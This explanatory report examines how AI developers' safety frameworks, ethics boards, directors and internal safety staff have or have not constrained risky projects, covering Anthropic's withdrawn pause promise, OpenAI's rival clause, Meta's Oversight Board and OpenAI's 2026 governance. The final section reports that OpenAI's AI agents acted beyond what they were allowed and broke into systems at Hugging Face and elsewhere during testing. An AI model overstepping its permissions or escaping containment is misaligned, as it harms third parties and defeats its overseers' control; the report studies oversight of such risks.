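Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, missing a C+ by only 0.02 points. The broad ranking is more informative, as are the low grades on existential safety, where even the best companies got a D+.

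Reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B- about four months after the company dropped its promise to pause, so a good grade is not evidence that a framework binds the company that wrote it. The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

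### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic (2023) introduced its first policy as a public commitment that would evolve over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever safety procedures could not keep up as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Later versions gave the company progressively more discretion.

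| Version | If the required safeguards are not ready | If a rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay the model | Might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| May 2025 | Use equivalent stopgaps, or else withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models | Might lower its safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
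| July 2026 | No general promise to wait | Promises to delay only if Anthropic is well ahead or its rivals are demonstrably safe |

Some of the smaller changes came just as a rule was about to matter. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In May 2025 it changed its stricter security standard so that the standard no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from the few employees able to steal a model. These reasons may well be right, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company that amends a rule just before it applies is correcting a mistake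 or avoiding a breach.

Anthropic also dropped a threshold that had become hard to judge, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that on 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The present version has no threshold at that level, though a separate one on sabotage by AI systems covers part of the same danger. To its credit, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, similar to the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

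Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February rewrite the most significant update the policy has had. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for it:

- Tests had left the company unsure whether models had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
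- The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt governments to act. Instead, the political climate had turned against regulation.
- It might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

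Anthropic publicly cited competition as one reason for the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

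Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Some employees had presented it as a firm commitment, unlike vaguer assurances that the company would not push AI capabilities forward. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

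Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause. The old policy allowed amendments with the board's approval, and Anthropic says the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals carried on, had not yet arisen. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped the promise partly because pausing might come to hurt it. Its argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe is also open to doubt. In Gan's model of a three-company race, described earlier, one company's restraint still reduced the risk of catastrophe, though by much less than a common rule did. The model doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't test Anthropic's claim that a careful developer at the frontier raises safety standards elsewhere.

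The new policy is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and share a complete version with at least 200 employees, many of whom could notice a misleading omission. It must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The Trust can demand an outside review. These rules make a breach easier to detect, but the new policy commits Anthropic to less overall than the old one did.

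They also rely on measures that Anthropic controls. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two of the thresholds since the previous report. The company has also set public goals, which it describes as less than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build a method at least as effective as paying outsiders to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. This is probably real progress, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

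### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the model's risk after safeguards as medium or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

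OpenAI's framework previously ruled out releasing models that posed more than medium risk after safeguards. Its new risk levels describe what a model could do without safeguards, so a model rated "high risk" now could also have been acceptable under the old version. Fortune (2025) made the change sound bigger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models.

The clause about rivals more clearly loosens OpenAI's requirements. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are stronger. Outsiders would at least learn from the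 announcement that OpenAI had used the clause, but OpenAI would still make all the judgments itself, including how strong a rival's hidden safeguards are.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. If five developers each release a model with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is almost 10%, but each developer can argue that it adds little to the danger its rivals have already created.

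OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance. A TechCrunch report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked the revision to pressure to release models quickly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly balanced critique, praised the new version for its clearer structure and for covering misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of confidence that safeguards must reach.

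The revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that can delay a model's release. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed out that the Critical level in the framework's first version described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and argued that the developer is still responsible even if society also needs to respond.

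In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on compliance with Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its voluntary practices (OpenAI, 2026). It was still using the framework's thresholds in August. Anthropic also keeps a separate legal document. This separation could matter where a law penalises a company for violating its own framework, because the law may not cover the document with the most ambitious promises. OpenAI has since said it will broaden the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, it was still working out rules that would require a documented safety argument before major training runs (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

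### A promise with a number in it

Precise wording doesn't help much if only the company can see the figures. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Someone with access to the accounts could check that figure, unlike a promise to act "as appropriate".

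In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

Even this pledge was ambiguous. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year. The pledge could have meant 20 units a year for four years, or 20 units in total, an average of 5 a year. If OpenAI's computing then grew to 300 units a year, safety research would get 6.7% of it on the first reading and 1.7% on the second. OpenAI could also argue that it has not yet broken the pledge, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and it could have planned to provide most of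 the computing near the end. But it closed the team less than a year after announcing it, which makes that argument hard to take seriously.

The public learned about the shortfall because staff talked. Because the pledge was a number rather than a general principle, they could compare it with what they had received. But OpenAI published no accounts that would show whether it had kept the pledge, and it faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

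### When a framework changed what a company did

The best evidence that frameworks can work comes from Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical weapons. Its 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model crossed a higher threshold of danger. In October 2024 the company published a plan for filters that would check users' requests and the model's answers. It began using them in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it developed the filters because of the policy.

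Outsiders can confirm much of this account. The requirement was public long before the safeguard existed, and paid testers have looked for weaknesses in the filters. The security measures around the model's weights are much harder to check. Outsiders also can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model, because the safeguards were ready in time and, according to Anthropic, at a reasonable cost. The case is therefore good evidence that a framework can get a company to make affordable improvements, but weak evidence that it can stop a launch.

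OpenAI's framework faced a more expensive test in August 2026. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. (The section on directors and internal safety staff returns to OpenAI's pauses that year.)

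The framework appears to have worked as intended, but it may not have been the only cause of the delay. OpenAI applied the stricter rules while it was still unsure of the danger, and the delay was costly. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, attributes the slowdown to both the results on Astra and the breach at Hugging Face. That embarrassing security failure gave the company strong reasons to slow down even without a framework. The government agencies and safety organisations that OpenAI invited to test Astra could check the model's capabilities, but not why managers had delayed it.

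Anthropic's restraint later that year is even harder to attribute to its policy. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its framework shortly before its stock market flotation. At the time, the Future of Life Institute was criticising Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

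In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary moves towards a law he would like to see, which would include limits on speed. Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own, it was holding back models without such a promise. A company's leaders may restrain it because they believe the danger is real, or because they want to persuade a government to restrain every company. If Anthropic's policy did not require this pause, the company can end it without breaking or amending the policy.

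## What have ethics boards and advisory councils been able to change?

Ethics boards and advisory councils have changed companies' products and content policies. But there is no well-documented case of one stopping a frontier developer from building or releasing a model, and companies have gone ahead with other projects against their advisers' wishes.

### How to design an ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when designing such a board. The board might advise the directors, review model releases, help assess risks, interpret the company's principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. What it can achieve depends partly on whether it is inside or outside the company.

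Employees on an internal board are more likely than outsiders to spot a problem, because they know their colleagues and how the company works, but they are also easier to silence. Managers can disband the board whenever they like, and members who oppose a profitable project may suffer for it. Members of an external board work under a contract and can oppose management more freely, but they have only public information and whatever the company shares with them. The company could withhold a document, send it late or bury the important part in a long report.

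Schuett and colleagues suggest, as partial remedies, that external members could attend project meetings or get to know a few trusted employees. Members should still cross-check what they hear, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative.

A company that appoints every member can steer a board over time. Schuett and colleagues therefore think a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. Pay is awkward too. Unpaid members can't give the work much time, while a company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage. Paying several years' funding into a trust in advance weakens that leverage. (A later section looks at how far such ties bias people's judgement.)

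A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but a company that ignored a decision would at worst be liable for breach of contract. Members of a purely advisory board have to rely on other kinds of pressure, such as publishing their advice or resigning, which may lead employees or shareholders to press the company too. These actions can raise L, the company's loss from going ahead in the earlier inequality.

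The table compares six bodies on these points. (Membership figures for Axon, Microsoft and Meta are from around 2020 to 2023.)

| Body | Members | Pay | What it published | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, promised in 2014 | Never announced | Unknown | Nothing | Unclear |
| Google's external council, 2019 | 8 outsiders chosen by Google | Not disclosed | Nothing, though it planned summaries | Advice |
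| Axon's ethics board, until 2022 | 11 outsiders; Axon's directors appointed the first | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting | Two annual reports | Advice |
| Microsoft's Aether committee | 20 employees | Ordinary salaries | No regular reports | Advice |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 outsiders; a special committee appointed the first | Reportedly six figures | Reasoned decisions and annual reports | Binding on single posts, otherwise advice |
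| OpenAI's well-being council, from 2025 | 8 outsiders chosen by OpenAI | Not disclosed | Nothing | Advice |

### DeepMind and Google

When Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board that would oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Neither company published the members' names, the information they received or any advice they gave. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that a legal agreement gave the board control over any AI with human-level general ability that DeepMind might build. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a DeepMind safety council that met only once, at Musk's company SpaceX. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's bid for more independence, and that a council of mostly Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's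 work.

The promised board may have had real power on paper, but outsiders have no sign that it used any. Secrecy also deprived its members of their main leverage, since outsiders can't notice a resignation from a board whose members are unknown. There is a little more evidence about a later, internal committee at DeepMind. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, though they rely on DeepMind's own account.

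Google's external council of 2019 planned four meetings a year but held none, and it never gave advice. Employees petitioned against the inclusion of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender rights, and critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter. Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it, so nobody can tell whether Google would have listened to it. Schuett and colleagues conclude that a poor choice of first members can end a board before it begins work.

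### Axon's drones and cameras

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its ethics board met twice a year, with staff support from the Policing Project at New York University. In 2019 the board considered whether Axon should add facial recognition to the cameras and advised against it, partly because the technology was not accurate enough and worked less well for some groups of people. Axon agreed not to sell it, although police forces might have bought it.

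The board was less successful with drones. Axon consulted it on a plan to let police use drones armed with Tasers, and in spring 2022 a majority of members voted against even a limited trial. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, it did so without consulting the board first. Nine of the 11 members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project within days.

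The resignations probably helped stall Axon's plan, although it had drawn wide criticism and might have stalled anyway. They also effectively ended the board. Later that year the company announced a new council that would give feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called the test early field research and argued that the technology had improved. Better accuracy would answer part of the old board's 2019 objection, but the board had also wanted communities to debate the technology before police adopted it. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, criticised Axon for going ahead without enough public discussion or outside evaluation. Axon had followed the 2019 advice for about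 six years, and the people who gave it no longer had any formal role when the company changed course.

### Microsoft's Aether committee

Aether advises Microsoft's leaders on AI and brings engineers into its working groups, so it should have the informational advantages of an internal board. Eric Horvitz, the senior Microsoft researcher who helped found it, said in 2018 that the company had turned down significant sales because of its recommendations. In other deals, he said, Microsoft had written limits on facial recognition into the contract.

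If this is right, Aether stopped Microsoft from making some sales, which few external boards have managed to do at their companies. But Horvitz named no customers and gave no figures. The committee publishes no regular list of its recommendations, so outsiders can't compare these successes with the times Microsoft overruled it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has the strongest design of the six. Meta pays into a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the Board's members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Meta appointed the trustees, but the Board's charter doesn't allow them to remove a member for decisions about content.

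Meta can't take back money it has given the Oversight Board's trust, but the Board still depends on Meta for further funding. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records a $30 million contribution to fund operations through 2027, along with "targeted budget cuts". In May 2026 Meta extended the funding through 2028, as Reuters reported in *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), but the Board did not disclose the amount.

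The Oversight Board's power is strongest over individual posts, where Meta must carry out its rulings, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. But in 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Nearly half of the 65 concerned posts on which Meta had already reversed its own decision. The Board can influence far more posts through its recommendations about Meta's rules. These are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

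The Board's own count of what happened to its recommendations, as of August 2025, was as follows.

| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it did it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
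| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

Meta's acceptance rate depends heavily on what counts as acceptance. It is 19% if only proven and complete implementation counts, and 34% if partial implementation counts too. Adding progress reports and unproven claims brings it to 77%, although the Board's headline figure is 74%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80% of 326 recommendations, but this includes those that Meta has only agreed to explore. All these figures also count a reworded notice the same as a new rule for billions of users.

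Some of the changes were substantial. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous, and it removed more content over this word than over any other. It ended the blanket ban on the Oversight Board's advice. The Board's data team then found that the daily number of posts that used the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. News from the Middle East could also have affected how often people used the word, so the new rule may not account for the whole increase. The Board measured the result itself, using a Meta database open to researchers, instead of relying on the company's account.

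Meta also began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024 after a Board recommendation. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items and clicked on about 6 million of them to learn more.

In January 2025, Meta made a much larger change to its rules. It announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, stopped scanning for "less severe" violations and loosened its rules on hate speech. Users could now call gay people mentally ill or describe women as "household objects or property", as The Star reported in *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company gave no data on error rates. In April, the Board publicly criticised the changes and made 17 recommendations, but the new rules were already in force and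 it had no power to suspend them.

Meta continued to consult the Board. According to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board later agreed to review for the first time how Meta disables accounts, and to advise on expanding Community Notes outside the United States. Community Notes lets users add context to posts, and Meta had already chosen it to replace fact-checkers in the United States, so the advice concerned how to extend the policy. In December 2025, the Board looked back on five years of work and admitted to frustrations, as Dawn reported in *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

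In two rulings in September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and it made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board judged the video of the councillor, which Meta had left up, to be hate speech against refugees. The Board called Meta's approach to deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", but again it could order only the removal of the posts.

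Even Meta's Oversight Board has no say in how Meta trains its AI models or whether it releases them. An equivalent for frontier AI would need binding power over each release, and a release is worth far more to a company than any one post.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, while facing criticism over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. The eight members specialized in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI gave them the job of advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI, and added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

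Hours later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He defended the plan by writing that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

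OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead, and it kept working on the feature. At one point OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which could have exposed some 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly under-age users to erotic chats.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, citing higher priorities but also acknowledging internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month it shelved the feature with no release date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons. Training data with sexual content led the models to produce illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted the feature fitted OpenAI's mission. Investors questioned why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside",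 and OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a relaunch.

The council got the result it wanted, but its advice was not enough on its own. OpenAI carried on for weeks after the council's unanimous warning and stopped when the project also looked difficult and unprofitable. The council may still have had some influence. Its warning could have strengthened the case of sceptical staff and investors, and OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment, which was one of the council's main concerns.

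The council seems to have had more influence on features that OpenAI already wanted. The company credits individual members with helping it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI also describes working with the council and a network of doctors on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six members instead of eight, without an explanation. The two who were no longer listed may have left for reasons unrelated to adult mode.

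### Legitimacy or pressure?

Companies' wish to look responsible seems to explain only part of this record. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for principles that serve mostly as public relations, and a board can serve the same purpose. OpenAI's council fits this description fairly well, since the company announced it prominently and then told it that a contested decision was already made. Axon's replacement of a rebellious board with a narrower one also fits. But public relations alone can't easily explain why Axon went without facial recognition for six years, or why Meta pays tens of millions of dollars for a Board that regularly overrules it and publishes the reasons.

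Another reading is that advisers have influence because companies look bad when they are seen to ignore them. If so, companies should give way more often when a disagreement becomes public. Axon gave way within days. Similarly, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how a proposal from OpenAI's own safety researchers, that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break, stalled for months until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Adult mode is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had already postponed it before The Wall Street Journal revealed the council's opposition.

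Meta's policy change in January 2025 is the clearest case against the second reading. The Board's criticism was public and detailed, with 17 recommendations, but Meta kept the main changes. Publicity hurts a company only if the people it depends on object. The new American administration was hostile to content moderation, so Meta had political reasons to welcome the Board's criticism, or at least to put up with it.

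The two readings are compatible. Advisers give a company legitimacy and can threaten to withdraw it, but the threat is weaker when the project is worth more to the company. A public walkout that would cost a company $20 million could stop a project worth $10 million, but not one worth $1 billion. This may be why advisers have had more success with labels, notices and minor products than with a company's main strategy, and it makes it less likely that an advisory council could hold back a frontier model.

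Resigning also limits members' later influence, because they lose access to information and the company can choose more agreeable successors. Members who stay can keep arguing, but the company continues to benefit from their reputations. A credible threat to resign may therefore be more useful than a resignation, provided that the company has made the members' names public.

All of this evidence comes from a skewed sample. If an adviser privately talks a manager out of a dangerous project, there may be no announcement, resignation or news story. Staff may also drop an idea because they expect the board to object, and then even the board never hears of it. Journalists mostly learn about quarrels, while companies publicise advice they were happy to take, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. The true record could be better or worse than the public one, and the uncertainty is greatest for internal committees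 such as Aether, where quiet influence is most plausible.

Meta must reply to its Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, which puts refusals on the record along with acceptances. An AI developer could do the same for its advisers by logging each piece of advice before the decision and publishing the log later, with trade secrets removed. The log would still miss projects that staff never proposed because they expected advisers to object, but it would show how often the company took advice that cost it money.

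## Can directors, trustees and internal safety staff stop a risky project?

Directors can order a company to stop a project, which an adviser can't, but only if they know what the company is doing. Engineers and safety staff are usually the first to see a problem at an AI developer, and their warnings have to pass through managers who want the project finished. In 2026 OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before the company's models broke into another firm's systems, but they let the tests continue. OpenAI later paused some of its work, mostly after the break-in became public.

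### What legal authority adds to advice

A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, so managers who refuse its instruction to delay a release may lose their jobs. Directors also have better access to information than advisers do. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a director may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job.

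That right doesn't help much if a director doesn't know what to ask for. In 2015 three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. According to a shareholder's lawsuit, managers had known for years that tests were finding listeria in the plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The directors could have halted production at any time. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed, because directors must at least try to set up a system for monitoring the most important safety risks of their business. Plaintiffs rarely win such cases, though, and directors who hear about a risk and misjudge it usually aren't liable.

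A board can miss most serious problems when reports pass through managers and executives first. Suppose, for illustration, that staff notice 80% of serious problems, their managers pass on half of those, and executives pass on half of what they hear. The directors would then learn of only 20% of serious problems, and could stop no more than that even if they always acted. If staff reported everything they noticed straight to a director, the board could act on up to 80%, with no new legal powers.

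### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies try to keep their directors informed with the "three lines" model, whose best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the teams that run the work and manage its everyday risks. The second is a risk function, whose specialists set limits and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing their job. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board, and the company normally can't remove their chief without the board's approval.

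Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can hack into computer networks. The team running the test has to keep the model contained. The risk function decides how much containment the test needs and, ideally, can stop the test. Some months later, an internal auditor picks 20 tests at random, compares their logs with the rules, and tells the directors how often staff left an alert unanswered. A pattern of unanswered alerts would be enough to worry a competent board, even if the auditor couldn't tell which model was dangerous.

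| Line | At AI companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that run the work | Every developer has them | They face release deadlines |
| Risk function | OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group; Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives make or share the final decision |
| Internal audit | Seven of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on it | Safety problems may reach directors only through management |

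At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates can reject the risk function's advice on a release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Outsiders can't be sure how much of this function remains. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

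Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision, and is therefore badly placed to challenge a risk after approving it.

Internal audit may be the hardest line to fill. Large listed companies generally have internal auditors, but they mostly check financial controls and may not be able to tell whether a safety test was any good. The Accord's layers follow a similar pattern, with an outside auditor instead of an internal one. Having all three lines does not guarantee that risks are controlled. Many banks had them before the 2008 financial crisis, and some teams may take more risks because they expect another line to catch their mistakes.

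### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not need anyone else's approval to do this. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Investors also put heavy pressure on the board. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was on his way back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

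Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, though people often describe it as a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. The episode is therefore evidence of whether directors could remove a popular chief executive, but offers little evidence of whether they could halt a particular project. The two are connected because a board backs up its other orders with the threat of dismissal, and a chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another.

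The dispute was partly about what the board had been told. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair responded that the review had found that safety concerns did not motivate the dismissal. Toner's account gives only one side of a bitter dispute. If she is right about ChatGPT, though, the directors had no chance to stop the release, despite their full authority over it, because they did not know about it beforehand.

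### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

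The committee's authority became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its commercial operations became a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions for not challenging the plan.

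According to Stokel-Walker, California's agreement with OpenAI lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The committee, which sits within the nonprofit, can require changes to safety procedures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, so it doesn't have to show that management broke a rule. The agreement also requires the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security.

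OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, but it would have trouble dropping promises made to officials who can take it to court. Those promises are probably the strongest formal limit on any leading developer.

Their weak point is that many people sit on both boards. If the foundation considered dismissing the commercial company's directors, many of its board members would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she said that for directors with both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, which partly answers this concern.

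### The warnings of 2026

The new arrangements were tested within a year. The ignored staff warnings mentioned earlier came from two employees, who told top executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In Business Standard's fuller reprint (2026), the workers said that OpenAI added no security protocols. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

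OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, along with a longer technical report. OpenAI disclosed two more occasions when staff might have acted, which Sabin (2026) describes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did the public know? |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees warn executives about monitoring | Not until 29 September |
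| Late May | A team sees AI agents doing things they are not allowed to do | Not until 26 August |
| 27 June | A security alert reaches on-call staff, who let the test continue | Not until 26 August |
| July | OpenAI's models break into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere | From 21 July |
| August | OpenAI restricts work on its Astra model, then slows development more widely | Yes |
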